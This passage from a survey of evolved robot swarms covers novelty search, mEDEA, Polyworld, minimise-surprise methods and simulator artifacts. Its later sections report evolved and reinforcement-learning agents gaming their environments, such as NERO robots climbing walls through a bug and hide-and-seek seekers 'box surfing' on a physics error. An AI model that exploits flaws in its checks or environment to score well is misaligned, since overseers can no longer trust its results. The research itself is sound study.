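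Suppose the description is a single number, the robots' average distance from the centre of the group on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that k is 2 and the search has already produced swarms at 0.50, 0.52 and 0.55. A new swarm at 0.53 has a novelty of 0.015, while a tightly gathered swarm at 0.10 has a novelty of 0.41 and a widely scattered one at 0.90 has 0.365. The search rewards gathering and scattering almost equally, even if the designer wants only gathering. After the search has produced many tight clusters, another one receives little reward.

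Because the search does not converge on a best behaviour, its last generation may be no better at the task than an earlier one. Gomes and colleagues therefore also calculated the ordinary fitness of every controller and saved the best. These scores did not affect which controllers reproduced.

### Several ways to gather and to share

For gathering, Gomes and colleagues used seven robots that could sense one another only within 25 centimetres and started at least 50 centimetres apart. The score was

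F = (1/N) · Σ (1 − dᵢ),

where dᵢ is robot i's distance from the centre of the group at the end of the trial, scaled to between 0 and 1. This function was not deceptive, and 29 of the 30 goal-directed runs reached high scores. It did slow the search down at first, because robots that stay put or wander at random keep roughly the distance they started with, while many early attempts to do something else make it worse. About 40 per cent of the controllers in the goal-directed runs showed no gathering of this sort, compared with 10 per cent under novelty search.

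The goal-directed runs mostly arrived at one strategy. The robots drove in large circles, stopped when they met, and left again if the cluster stayed small. Novelty search often found this too, and its best version matched the goal-directed scores. It also found strategies that the goal-directed runs had missed:

- Robots drove to the walls, followed them for a while, and then curved back through the middle of the arena, where they formed a loose cluster.
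- Robots drove straight to a wall and waited there or followed it, and stopped when they met.
- Robots that met began to follow one another, until the whole swarm moved in single file.

Robots that head for the walls spread out at first, which lowers the swarm's score until they have also learned to meet there. Selection for gathering therefore tends to discard wall-using controllers before they become useful. Gomes and colleagues knew of no earlier report of evolved robots using walls to gather, although cockroaches gather this way.

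At the charging station, novelty search reliably found controllers that kept four or five robots alive. When they succeeded, both methods produced the same three ways of sharing the station. In one, a robot left the station when another approached and wandered until it returned to charge. In another, the robot circled the station until its energy ran low. In the third, the robot charged to a certain level, moved a short distance away and stood almost still until it needed to charge again. Standing still saves energy here too, but these robots do it after finding the station.

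### Choosing which differences count

The success at the charging station depended on how Gomes and colleagues described behaviour. They used two numbers, the share of robots that survived and the average energy of the robots still alive. These are nearly the same as the two terms of the fitness function. By choosing them, the designers built in the assumption that survival mattered, even though novelty search did not favour higher survival over lower.

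Adding average speed and average distance from the station significantly lowered the best scores. The search could produce endless new combinations of speed and distance without keeping robots alive, which was much easier than finding new numbers of survivors. In almost all the kinds of behaviour it explored, at most one robot survived.

A description can be longer without being too broad. For gathering, Gomes and colleagues recorded the average distance from the centre and the number of clusters every five seconds, which gave 100 numbers. This description worked slightly better than either measure alone. The numbers were closely related, since a swarm in many clusters cannot also be tightly packed and robots cannot jump across the arena between measurements. At the charging station, by contrast, speed could vary freely while survival stayed at zero.

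A narrow description can make different behaviours look the same. The two-number description ignored speed, and it less often led to robots that charged and then waited nearby, which Gomes and colleagues considered one of the most interesting solutions. In the gathering task, recording distances led to more strategies that used walls, while counting clusters led to more following. The designers had asked for neither, but their choice of measurements affected how often each appeared.

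Combining novelty with fitness solved the problem of the broad description. One method gave novelty 75 per cent of the weight and fitness 25 per cent. Another let only controllers above a minimum fitness compete on novelty, and raised the minimum as the population improved. Both methods scored highly on the charging-station task with all four numbers in the description, and still found a wide range of behaviours.

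Gomes and Christensen tried to remove the designer's influence on the description by building it from the robots' own sensor readings and motor commands. They weighted novelty at 70 per cent and fitness at 30. The best of these general descriptions did about as well as one made for the task, and at the charging station all of them led to higher scores than fitness alone. The designer still had to make some choices, such as how finely to divide the trial. At the charging station, averages over 50 short periods worked significantly better than one average over the whole trial. Gomes and Christensen also point out that averaging over robots can make the description meaningless when the robots are doing different jobs.

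### Looking for whatever a swarm can do

Brown, Turner and colleagues (2016), in *Discovery and Exploration of Novel Swarm Behaviors given Limited Robot Capabilities*, set no task because they wanted to catalogue everything a swarm of very simple robots could do. Each of their 30 simulated robots had two wheels, no memory and one sensor, which detected only whether another robot was straight ahead. A controller consisted of four numbers, the speeds of the two wheels with and without a robot in view.

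They described each swarm by five measurements: average speed, how far the robots were from their centre, how much those distances varied, and two measures of rotation. After 100 generations they had an archive of 8,020 behaviours. They sorted these into groups by computer and then watched a typical example from each. Besides swarms with no coherent pattern, they found five behaviours:

- Cyclic pursuit, in which the robots form an evenly spaced, revolving circle.
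- Aggregation, in which they gather into one cluster.
- Dispersal, in which they spread out.
- Milling, in which they chase each other round without forming a perfect circle.
- Wall following, in which they slide along the edge of the arena.

Brown and colleagues already knew that such robots could perform cyclic pursuit and aggregation, and they reported the other three behaviours as new. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, Mattson and Brown (2023) credit the earlier work only with milling, although Brown worked on both papers. Whether a behaviour counts as new depends partly on which earlier work the researchers compare it with.

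The sorting method also affected the catalogue. One procedure divided the archive into groups of roughly equal size and yielded all five behaviours. Another picked out isolated groups, many of which were versions of cyclic pursuit that differed in speed and size.

### Human judgements of similarity

Choosing the five measurements by hand takes expertise, so Mattson and Brown wanted to replace them with people's judgements of which behaviours look alike. They turned the last part of each simulation into a small picture of the robots' paths and trained a neural network to convert it into five numbers. The network first learned to give similar numbers to a picture and to a cropped and rotated copy of it. Then a person sorted some of the pictures into known kinds of behaviour or marked them as new. From these labels, the network learned to give more similar numbers to two pictures of the same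 kind than to two of different kinds.

On test pictures of the one-sensor robots, the trained network put the matching pair closer together 88 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the hand-picked measurements. When the robots had a second sensor, whose angle could also evolve, the figures were 74 and 68 per cent. Novelty search based on the network found an average of 6.1 kinds of behaviour in two-sensor swarms, compared with 5.1 using the measurements. Both averages count "random" as a kind.

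The two-sensor experiments produced two patterns that Mattson and Brown had not seen before in such robots: a ring of robots circling inside another ring, and a closed path with inward bends. The bent path appeared once in 160 random samples and occasionally in searches with the hand-picked measurements, but never in searches with the trained network. Labels can teach a network only about patterns in the labeled pictures, so a very rare pattern is easy to miss.

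Human judgement also decided which controllers were worth simulating. About 78 per cent of random one-sensor controllers produced nothing that Mattson and Brown found interesting. After they filtered out controllers that were very slow, stayed near their starting point or hardly reacted to other robots, the uninteresting share fell to 40 per cent. The filter rejected 230 uninteresting controllers, but also 12 that produced recognisable patterns.

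Mattson, Clark and Brown (2023), in *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots*, then gave each robot in a 24-robot swarm one of two controllers. They catalogued 23 behaviours, 18 of them new for robots this simple. In one, a line of robots chased others that backed away, and in another, some robots tried to fence in the rest. Most of the 23 combined two patterns already known from swarms whose robots all had the same controller.

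Novelty search was sometimes worse than picking controllers at random. It failed most clearly when the researchers described behaviour with a neural network trained on ordinary photographs. In one comparison, 72 per cent of the examples selected from the novelty archive were uninteresting, compared with 27 per cent of those from a random archive of the same size. The search had found many swarms whose behaviour produced different numbers in the network but looked to a person like the same aimless motion. Gomes and colleagues had seen a similar problem when they used speed and distance to describe behaviour at the charging station.

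When the researchers showed a person the three most novel behaviours after each of 50 generations, the person found an average of 16.7 distinct behaviours, compared with 8.7 for the best fully automatic method. This comparison favours the new method because the person saw 150 behaviours, while the automatic methods returned only 20 examples for labelling. A person looking at 150 random swarms found about 12, so novelty search helped, but much of the gain came from looking at more swarms. The researchers judged the behaviours themselves, and other people might have grouped them differently.

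### From simulated patterns to real robots

All of these catalogues came from simulation. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, tested their discoveries on eight small wheeled robots that cost about $80 each. They first measured how the robots moved, sensed and collided, and adjusted the simulator to match. They also limited the simulated robots to 9 centimetres a second, less than half the real robots' top speed, because fast robots often drove past others without detecting them.

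This time they used no human labels to train the network that described behaviour. Three searches with this network found aggregation, cyclic pursuit and dispersal. Searches with the five older measurements never found dispersal, which those measurements often failed to distinguish from random motion. A person still had to sort the results, since about half of the examples from either method showed no collective pattern.

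The searches with both descriptions produced 30 controllers with a recognisable pattern. About 70 per cent worked on the real robots at the first attempt, and 27 of the 30 worked within three attempts without any adjustment. Of the 18 controllers found in the original simulator, only 4 worked at the first attempt and 5 within three. That simulator also produced milling and wall following, which never worked on the real robots because friction stopped them from sliding past each other and along walls. Brown and colleagues had also used a frictionless arena, so at least some of the wall following in their catalogue may have depended on the lack of friction.

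The same discovered controller can produce different behaviours, even in simulation. In *Analytical Swarm Chemistry* (2025), Vega, Mattson and colleagues tested a known controller that turns a robot one way when it sees another robot and the other way when it does not. They varied the number of robots, their speed, their turning rate and what they could see, and ran ten simulations for each combination. The controller produced six outcomes, including a stable circle, an uneven oval, a pile-up and a swarm split into several groups. With the other settings fixed, the circle appeared only in a narrow band of combinations of group size and viewing angle.

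To make such a map, the researchers counted a pattern as a circle only if every robot kept moving and the farthest robot's distance from the centre exceeded the nearest one's by less than 1 per cent. They call this pattern milling, although it is closer to what Brown and colleagues call cyclic pursuit. Its success on real robots therefore does not contradict the failure of looser milling in the other experiment.

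Vega and colleagues used the maps to choose settings for larger wheeled robots with cameras. Six robots formed a stable circle, and eight robots with a different controller spread out evenly. The maps also predicted a stable circle for seven robots, but the real robots formed a circle that gradually broke apart.

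## Groups evolved with no stated task

Novelty search can run without a goal, but it still gives every behaviour a score. Three systems from other researchers leave out the task in different ways, and their groups still settled into recognisable habits. In the first, robots copy their controllers to the robots they meet, without being scored. The second is a simulated ecology in which creatures live, breed and die. The third scores robots on how well they predict their own sensor readings, whatever they are doing.

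### Controllers that spread by meeting

Nicolas Bredeche and Jean-Marc Montanier wanted robots that could adapt after deployment, in surroundings their designers knew nothing about. A designer in that position cannot say which behaviour will work, and so cannot write a fitness function for it. Bredeche and Montanier (2010), in *Environment-driven Embodied Evolution in a Population of Autonomous Agents*, relied instead on implicit fitness, which is selection that follows from surviving and spreading copies, with no score written by a designer. Their algorithm, mEDEA (the letters stand for "minimal environment-driven distributed evolutionary adaptation"), runs separately on every robot:

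1. The robot drives under its current controller for a fixed period, 400 time steps in the simulations, and constantly broadcasts a copy of that controller over a short range.
2. It stores the controllers it receives from other robots.
3. At the end of the period it deletes its own controller.
4. It picks one of the stored controllers at random, changes it slightly and uses it for the next period.
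5. If it has received none, it stops and waits until a passing robot sends it one.

No robot ever compares one controller with another. Selection arises because a controller that reaches many robots is on many lists when they pick. A controller on a list of L has a 1 in L chance of being the one picked, so the average number of copies it leaves is

E = Σ 1/Lⱼ,

where the sum runs over the robots j that received it. A controller that reaches ten robots, each with five on its list, leaves two copies on average. One that reaches only two such robots leaves 0.4. Reaching a stranded robot that hears from nobody else guarantees a copy.

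The formula also implies that selection disappears if all N robots meet one another. Every controller is then on N − 1 lists of length N − 1 and leaves one copy on average, however its robot behaved. The population then changes only by random drift, as Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues (2013) point out in *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*.

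Meeting others is not always enough, because a robot that runs out of energy stops broadcasting. Bredeche and Montanier tested this with 100 simulated robots in an arena with obstacles. For the first 75 generations the robots needed no energy. After that they had to collect food, but they received no signal of the change. Each robot could store 400 units of energy and used one per time step, so a full store lasted exactly one period. Food grew back more slowly when more than half the robots were active.

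Over 100 runs, the number of active robots and the number of controllers each one received rose during the first phase, fell when the rules changed, and then quickly recovered. In three runs the whole population died out after the change. In the others, the robots collected roughly as much energy as they used. Bredeche and Montanier did not find this surprising, since time spent collecting more food is time not spent meeting other robots. The algorithm did not reward a surplus, so it would not have suited a designer who wanted the robots to stockpile food.

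Without a score, the experimenters also had no direct way to tell whether later controllers were better than earlier ones, so they staged "battles". For each battle, they took one controller from each of ten randomly chosen generations, copied each into ten robots, switched off mutation and let the controllers spread for 100 generations. In more than 1,000 battles, controllers from later generations tended to take over more robots than those from early generations. This suggests that later controllers were generally better at spreading, but not that they were better at anything else.

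### A meeting place with no other value

In their 2013 paper, Bredeche and colleagues added a landmark called the sun to an otherwise empty simulated arena. Each robot received the sun's distance and direction. The sun gave the robots no light or energy, and they could drive through it. Every 50 generations, the sun moved to the opposite end of the arena.

The experimenters varied the population from 10 to 80 robots and tried three radio ranges. They ran each of the 213 combinations 24 times, then picked one run of each at random and classified it by hand.

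| What the population did | Share of the runs examined |
|---|---|
| Went towards the sun | 59% |
| Went to the side away from the sun | 8% |
| Split between two habits | 3% |
| Something else, such as following walls or changing habits | 10% |
| Died out | 20% |

Extinction mostly affected small populations with short radio ranges. In about three in four of the sampled runs where the population survived, the robots ended up going towards the sun. With populations of 50 or more, they did so in 85 per cent of all runs.

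The sun was useful only because other robots went there. Robots that head for the same place meet and add one another's controllers to their lists, so a habit of going to the sun spreads once enough robots share it. The far side of the arena served the same purpose in 8 per cent of the runs. It is probably a worse meeting place, because the sun marks a single point while robots that gathered on the far side tended to end up in the corners.

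Bredeche and colleagues wrote beforehand that some robots might use the sun as a compass and a place to meet, although the robots had no way to agree on this. They did not predict which habit a population would settle on, or whether it would settle on one at all.

They then tried the algorithm on real e-pucks, which are about 7 centimetres across, in an arena of 280 by 230 centimetres. A camera system tracked the robots and gave each one the distance and direction of an object that stood for the sun. It also restricted their wireless messages to nearby robots. The arena was so small that one robot could meet all the others in a single period, which caused the problem that the formula predicts. The experimenters therefore limited each list to the first 17 controllers received. For a robot that met everyone, this left out only one or two latecomers, so selection must have been weak when the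 robots mixed most. To prevent extinction, the experimenters had any robot that had been inactive for five periods start again with a random controller.

After 21 preliminary experiments, the researchers ran eight with similar settings, each planned for 20 robots. The one they describe in detail used 19 because a robot had broken down earlier. In the first 400 seconds, many of the robots began to go towards the sun. This behaviour then collapsed, and the number of active robots fell to eight. The behaviour returned more strongly, and by 1,400 seconds all 19 robots had been active, most of them near the sun. When an experimenter moved the sun, the number of active robots fell to 14, then recovered to 18 as the group slowly moved to the new position.

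The other seven experiments gave similar results, but the habit was less stable than in large simulated populations. Groups sometimes switched from following the sun to ignoring it, and at times no common habit was visible. Bredeche and colleagues attribute this to the small number of robots, which seems right because population size mattered so much in the simulations. The experiments show that the process works on physical robots, even with proximity sensors that reliably detected obstacles only within a centimetre.

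### The indolent cannibals of Polyworld

Living close to potential mates was also a winning strategy in Polyworld, a simulated ecology that Larry Yaeger built at Apple. Each creature has its own genes and a neural network that receives a narrow strip of the view ahead. *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (Yaeger, 1994) describes their seven actions: eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, widening or narrowing their view, and lighting up part of their bodies. Every action uses energy, and so does the neural network. The creatures regain energy by eating dead creatures or food that grows in the world. Two creatures produce a child if they overlap while both are trying to mate.

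Yaeger wanted complex survival strategies to appear without programming them, so he set no task. Once a population could maintain its numbers through births, only survival and reproduction determined which genes lasted. Before that point, if the population fell below a minimum, the program could add random creatures or breed new ones from those that scored highest on an improvised fitness function. This function rewarded eating, mating, living a full life span, dying with energy in reserve, and moving. Some runs never needed this help, and others never became self-sustaining.

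In one recurring type of population, the creatures hardly moved. They stayed beside their parents and offspring, mated with one another, fought, killed one another and ate the dead. Yaeger called them "indolent cannibals". In *Polyworld Movies*, a later commentary on recordings of the simulations, he recalls that for a while he got no other kind of population, which began to worry him.

The cause was a mistake in how the simulation tracked energy. Each newborn received a good supply of energy, but its parents did not have to provide any of it. Suppose a newborn starts with 100 units. If its parents contribute nothing, each birth adds 100 units to the world, and whoever kills and eats the child gains energy that nobody had to find. If the parents contribute 50 units each, eating the child can at best recover what they gave, and mating and fighting use additional energy. Yaeger corrected the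 error by making parents give the child a share of their own energy, with the size of the share set by their genes.

Yaeger concluded that the main benefit of staying put was a ready supply of mates, not the food from their young that the name he chose suggests. In the later commentary he describes the creatures as more like lazy "maters". When he stopped dead creatures from leaving any food, such populations still evolved, but he gives no counts from which to judge how much the food had added. The accounting error probably also made nearby mates more useful. Newborns received free energy, so parents needed little of their own to have children, and a creature surrounded by willing mates could leave many descendants whether or not anyone ate them.

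His two accounts of the correction differ slightly. In 1994 he reported that after the correction the behaviour appeared only occasionally, near the corners of the world, where creatures that controlled their movements poorly got stuck. In the later commentary, he wrote that he still sometimes saw clusters and moving swarms, but never again the static cannibal populations.

Other populations also found the least demanding way to live in the world they were given:

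- In a world without barriers, whose opposite edges joined, creatures ran straight ahead at full speed and were always ready to eat and mate. They ran into food and one another often enough to keep going.
- In worlds with walls at the edges, creatures ran round and round the perimeter. They found mates by running faster or slower than the others, or by stopping until another runner arrived. In one recorded run, they later evolved to stop near the end of their lives and produce three or four offspring with passing runners.
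- In a world where crossing the edge meant death, creatures turned in tight circles. This kept them away from the edge but still brought them to food and mates.

Yaeger called the first of these "an adequate, if not particularly interesting solution for that world". More complex behaviour appeared after he gave the creatures a more flexible kind of neural network. Some circled food while they ate it, and small swarms drifted through the world together. He suggests that swarming kept mates within reach, while drifting led the swarm to new food. Yaeger made these observations by eye while constantly changing the software, so they are better evidence of what evolved than of why it evolved.

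In a few later runs, Yaeger used a score throughout, rewarding creatures for the complexity of their neural activity, as measured by a mathematical formula, rather than for any task. Complexity rose to roughly three times the highest level reached in a set of runs under natural selection, but the creatures never paid much attention to their food. Natural selection had not done well in that world either, where the food moved and the barriers grew. The result still shows that a general measure can rise a long way without useful behaviour developing.

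### Robots that make their world predictable

Heiko Hamann and Tanja Katharina Kaiser use a different general-purpose score, the accuracy of a robot's predictions about its own sensors. In their method, called minimise surprise, every robot carries two neural networks. The actor chooses the robot's next action, and the predictor forecasts what its sensors will read afterwards. In its basic form, the fitness of a swarm is

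F = (1/(N · T · R)) · Σ (1 − |p − s|),

where p is the predicted reading and s the actual one, both between 0 and 1. The sum runs over all N robots, T time steps and R sensors, so a swarm that predicts everything correctly scores 1.

The formula has no term for the robots' actions. Those actions still affect the score because evolution selects the two networks as a pair, and the pair scores well only if the actor leads the robot into situations that the predictor can forecast. The project's website, *Minimize Surprise*, describes the group's behaviour as a desired by-product.

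An example with one sensor shows why group behaviour appears. Suppose the sensor reads 1 when another robot is directly ahead and 0 otherwise, and let q be the fraction of the time it reads 1. A predictor that always gives the same forecast does best by forecasting the more common reading, and its score is then the larger of q and 1 − q. Robots score 1 if they pack into a motionless cluster with each facing a neighbour (q = 1), or if they spread out of one another's range (q = 0). Robots that wander and see a neighbour half the time score 0.5, unless the predictor can find a pattern in the encounters.

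Gathering and dispersing both earn the best possible score, even though they are opposites. A straight line of robots does too, because each robot inside it always has a neighbour in front and behind and none at its sides. Swarms evolved by this method have done all three. Since they score equally, which one evolves must depend on chance and on how easy each arrangement is to reach. In a crowded arena, for instance, robots would have more trouble staying apart than forming a cluster.

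According to *Evolving Dynamic Collective Behaviors by Minimizing Surprise* (2023), all the behaviours the method had generated up to then were static or repetitive, because mostly constant sensor input is easy to predict. A lone robot could keep its readings constant by standing still, but a robot in a swarm cannot do this alone, because its readings also change when its neighbours move. The whole group therefore has to become regular, though it can stay active if its activity repeats.

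The score still produces variety. *The Predicting Swarm*, Kaiser's thesis on the method, reports a range of behaviours competitive with novelty search. The simulated robots assembled themselves into structures, and the behaviours survived damage to those structures. Evolution also worked despite sensor noise. The range does not include behaviour that responds flexibly to changing circumstances, which many practical tasks would need.

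### Ways to steer the outcome

Hamann and Kaiser can push the swarm towards a behaviour they want by changing the robots' surroundings or the robots themselves, including their sensors, so that this behaviour becomes the easiest to predict.

Researchers can also fix some or all of the predictions in advance. If every robot must predict a neighbour in front and behind and empty space at its sides, the robots can score well only by making those predictions come true, which they do by standing in lines. In *Self-Organized Construction by Minimal Surprise*, Kaiser and Hamann (2019) tried free and preset predictions with simulated robots that could push blocks around a grid. In both versions, the robots evolved to move the blocks into arrangements that made their surroundings more predictable. Kaiser and Hamann suggest using such controllers for construction by groups of robots.

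Presetting the predictions gives the swarm a task again. If the predictions are left free, the swarm may evolve any behavior that makes its surroundings regular, but if all of them are fixed, the formula measures how closely the robots' sensor readings match a pattern the designer chose. It is then an ordinary fitness function written in terms of sensor readings. Like other fitness functions, it can miss distinctions that matter to the designer, because robots in two separate lines may have nearly the same readings as robots in one.

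A third option is to add another reward. In the 2023 work on dynamic behaviour, researchers changed the environment and the robots' abilities, and added rewards for homing or for curiosity. Their preliminary experiments produced the first behaviours that varied with what the robots sensed. The curiosity reward encourages robots to seek the unfamiliar situations that the original score encourages them to avoid.

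The method has also worked outside simulation. *An Innate Motivation to Tidy Your Room* (2021) reports area-cleaning experiments with Thymio II robots, which are small, wheeled and made for teaching. Evolution ran on the robots as they operated, under central coordination. Clearing objects away scores well, presumably because an empty floor gives steadier readings than a cluttered one. A journal article published in December 2022 added more real-robot results, on basic swarm behaviours and object handling.

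### An objective without a task

All three systems have an objective, although none has a stated task. In mEDEA, the objective is the quantity E above, the average number of copies a controller leaves. No robot calculates E, but the copying rules make selection favour controllers with a higher E. In a self-sustaining Polyworld population, the objective is to leave offspring that also breed. The minimise-surprise method has an explicit formula for its objective, which differs from an ordinary fitness function only in measuring nothing specific to a task.

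Leaving out the task therefore did not remove the designers' influence. Bredeche and colleagues chose the radio range, which helped determine whether small populations survived. Yaeger nearly eliminated one way of life by changing who supplied a newborn's energy, without altering any score. Hamann and Kaiser chose the sensors, and so determined which parts of the world a robot had to predict. Ward and colleagues set how much energy a bite or a meal was worth to their wild prey and predators.

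It is much harder to say whether a group evolved with no stated task has failed. A motionless cluster was a failure for robots that were supposed to travel as a flock, but it is a perfect success under the minimise-surprise formula, which did not require the robots to go anywhere. The populations that met on the side away from the sun had not failed either, because going towards the sun was never the aim. Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming does not settle the question, because the designers intended no particular outcome for the group's behaviour.

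Swarms evolved without a stated task can still be judged by some standards. Extinction can reasonably be considered a failure in mEDEA, since Bredeche and Montanier built the algorithm to keep a population going in unknown surroundings. Researchers also hope for behaviour they have not specified. Dissatisfaction with static behaviour prompted the 2023 experiments, in which researchers added rewards for what they wanted to see. Kaiser and Hamann's approach uses a task-independent score, which, according to the project's website, spares the designer from specifying rewards but does not guarantee that the desired behaviour will emerge.

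The cannibals come closest to an ordinary failure. Yaeger had given the creatures no task, and they survived very well. The only error was in the world he had built, which created new energy at every birth, although he had meant the creatures to have to find the energy they spent.

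## Group strategies that depend on errors in the simulator

The indolent cannibals of Polyworld succeeded partly because a programming mistake gave every newborn free energy. The mistake did little harm because nobody planned to build physical versions of the creatures. Robot controllers, however, usually have to work on physical machines eventually. A strategy will fail on a real robot if it depends on a simulator artifact, a feature of the simulated world that the real one lacks. Simulated creatures have exploited artifacts many times, but cases in which an evolved group needed several robots at once to exploit one are much harder to find.

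### How selection finds an error

A simulator calculates motion in short time steps and simplifies friction, contact and sensing to save computation. Selection acts only on the score, so a point gained through a fault in these calculations counts as much as one gained by good driving. If a mutation makes a robot trigger a fault once in a trial and this raises its score by 1 per cent, its controller is more likely to have offspring, and some of them will trigger the fault more often. After enough generations, the whole population may depend on the fault.

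The search also has many chances to trigger a rare fault. Dorigo and colleagues' run with the s-bots was small, but it still scored 10,000 controllers. If each controller were an independent draw with a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a certain fault, a run of that size would have about a 63 per cent chance of triggering it at least once.

Lehman and colleagues describe how Karl Sims's simulated swimmers found a fault of this kind. The simulator used Euler's method, which treats forces as constant during each time step. The resulting error is small for slow movements and large for fast ones. For a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring, the method multiplies the energy at every step by

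1 + (ωΔt)²,

where ω is the speed of the oscillation in radians per second and Δt is the length of a step. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight oscillating at 1 radian per second gains about 10 per cent in energy over ten seconds. At 10 radians per second, its energy grows about 21,000-fold. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but they evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

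Selection can also make an error larger. In Cheney and colleagues' work on soft-bodied robots, the simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the steps became so long that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed the cells out with a strong upward force, which added energy that the robots used to vibrate across the floor. To stop this, the researchers raised the minimum body size, increased the damping at the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time steps.

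### Why groups add openings

A lone robot touches only the floor, the walls and the objects it handles. In a group, any two robots may also collide or disturb each other's sensors, and a swarm of 20 has 190 pairs.

In *Onboard Evolution of Human-Understandable Behaviour Trees for Robot Swarms*, Jones (2020) found collisions between robots the hardest part of the simulation to get right. The robots were small wheeled machines that had to push a frisbee to one end of an arena. When two of them collided, they touched at a point above the floor, and each tended to rock back slightly, which took weight off its wheels and reduced their grip. A two-dimensional simulator cannot easily represent this. Published figures for plastic suggested that the coefficient of friction between the robots should be 0.3 to 0.5 and that they should keep about 80 per cent of their speed when they bounced, but collisions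 simulated with such values looked absurd. Jones compared simulated collisions with recorded ones and lowered the friction to 0.15 and the bounce to 10 per cent, but the simulation still matched some collisions better than others.

Jones expected evolution to exploit the simulator's inaccuracies if nothing prevented it, so every robot had a fixed collision-avoidance routine that took priority over its evolved behaviour. The routine was a precaution, so the experiment does not show which exploits would have evolved without it.

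Errors in simulated sensors can also produce strategies that fail on real robots. The three robots that travelled in a line relied on interference between their infrared sensors, which was real and not an artifact of the simulator. But if the simulated beams had reached twice as far as the real ones, evolution might have produced a line with gaps too wide for real robots to sense across.

### Walking up walls in NERO

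Developers of the video game NERO (NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives), released in 2005, used evolution to train its simulated robots while people played. Players could put walls around the robots to teach them to get past obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls. According to Lehman and colleagues, the cause was a little-known bug in Torque, the software that ran the game's world. After the developers fixed it, the robots learned to walk around the walls.

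The wiggle that let NERO's robots climb walls is a clear case of evolution exploiting a simulator artifact, but it is not a collective exploit. NERO had many robots, but each could climb a wall alone, without another to hold it up, distract an opponent or take a different role.

### Hide-and-seek

A better-known example comes from reinforcement learning rather than evolution. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of one to three simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. All the agents used the same neural network, but each acted on its own observations. The arena contained walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents could drag the boxes and ramps or lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

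At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers' reward was the reverse. Neither team's reward depended directly on boxes or ramps. For the first 40 per cent of a game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

Baker and colleagues report six stages. The game counts are approximate, and the last comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

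| Strategy | Team | Games played before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | Early in training |
| Building a shelter from boxes | Hiders | 25 million |
| Climbing into the shelter by a ramp | Seekers | 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far away | Hiders | 110 million |
| Riding on boxes ("box surfing") | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes before building | Hiders | 458 million |

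The first four strategies would make sense in a game with real boxes, and some involved cooperation between hiders. Each hider often brought its own box to the building site. In a simpler arena, one hider dragged a ramp indoors while another moved a box and passed it to its teammate.

Box surfing depended on an error in how the simulator moved agents. The seekers dragged a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the shelter. In reality, someone standing on a loose box cannot move it along by pulling on it, because every force on the box comes with an equal and opposite force on the rider. In the simulation, an agent moved by applying a force to its own body, whether or not it was touching the ground, so an agent that held on to the box beneath it could carry the box along.

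Baker and colleagues had expected ramp locking to be the last stage, so surfing surprised them. They count surfing as one of the six stages of strategy, but also list it among the ways agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment. Like the wiggle in NERO, surfing needed only one agent. All six stages appeared even when the researchers trained with a single hider and a single seeker.

The hiders' response relied more on teamwork. Locking every box takes time, and teams of two and three hiders locked 25 and 36 per cent more boxes, respectively, than a lone hider. The hiders broke no law of physics, but they would have had much less reason to lock boxes they were not using, or to divide up that work, if the seekers had not exploited the fault.

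Baker and colleagues also tried a variant in which three hiders had to protect food from two seekers. They hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, while the seekers could not move, two hiders pushed them into a corner. The third followed at a distance and fetched a long box to help wall the seekers in, without blocking its team mates' way out. The researchers found this "completely surprising". The strategy exploited a rule of the game that immobilised the seekers but let others push them, not an error in the physics.

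Later researchers have reproduced parts of the sequence. *SRL* (2023), which describes a system for running reinforcement learning on more than ten thousand processor cores, reports the first four stages, ending with ramp locking. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, let the agents fly and again got chasing and fort building. They note that such results are hard to replicate when the original work is poorly documented. The agents in *AgentGarten* (2026) started with general knowledge instead of learning from nothing, and they soon began using tools. One seeker moved a ramp closer after a failed attempt and tried again. That version had one hider and one seeker, so it gives no evidence about teamwork.

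### Few exploits that need several robots

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to Lehman and colleagues' collection, presents 26 more anecdotes from machine learning. One category covers models that break the intended constraints of their training environment. Such behaviour is therefore common in learning systems generally, but there is little documentation of exploits in evolved robot swarms that require several robots.

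The closest cases involve robots that slide past one another. In one, Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues found milling in simulation, but friction prevented it on real robots. Milling takes several robots, and here it depended on an artifact of the simulator. However, the search rewarded unusual behaviour rather than success at a task, so the robots had not used the error to score well on an assigned task.

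Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) report in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* that simulated robots slipped past each other and along walls, while the real ones got stuck and formed clusters, mostly against the walls. The difference grew as more robots crowded into the same area. The evolved controllers worked well only where collisions did little to hurt their performance. This doesn't show that they had evolved to use the slipping, because they may never have had to avoid a jam in simulation.

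Researchers could help separate the two explanations by scoring the same controllers again in a simulator with corrected friction and tracing where they lost points. A controller that had exploited the slipping would lose the points it gained by pushing through crowds, while one that was merely unprepared would lose points only when it got stuck by accident.

Collective exploits may be more common than the few documented cases suggest. Researchers who work only in simulation may not notice an exploit, and those who do usually correct the simulator and report the later runs. Precautions such as Jones's collision avoidance also remove some opportunities for exploits. The published evidence supports only the conclusions that single agents exploit simulator errors and that groups have been found to depend on them.

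### Real robots as a test

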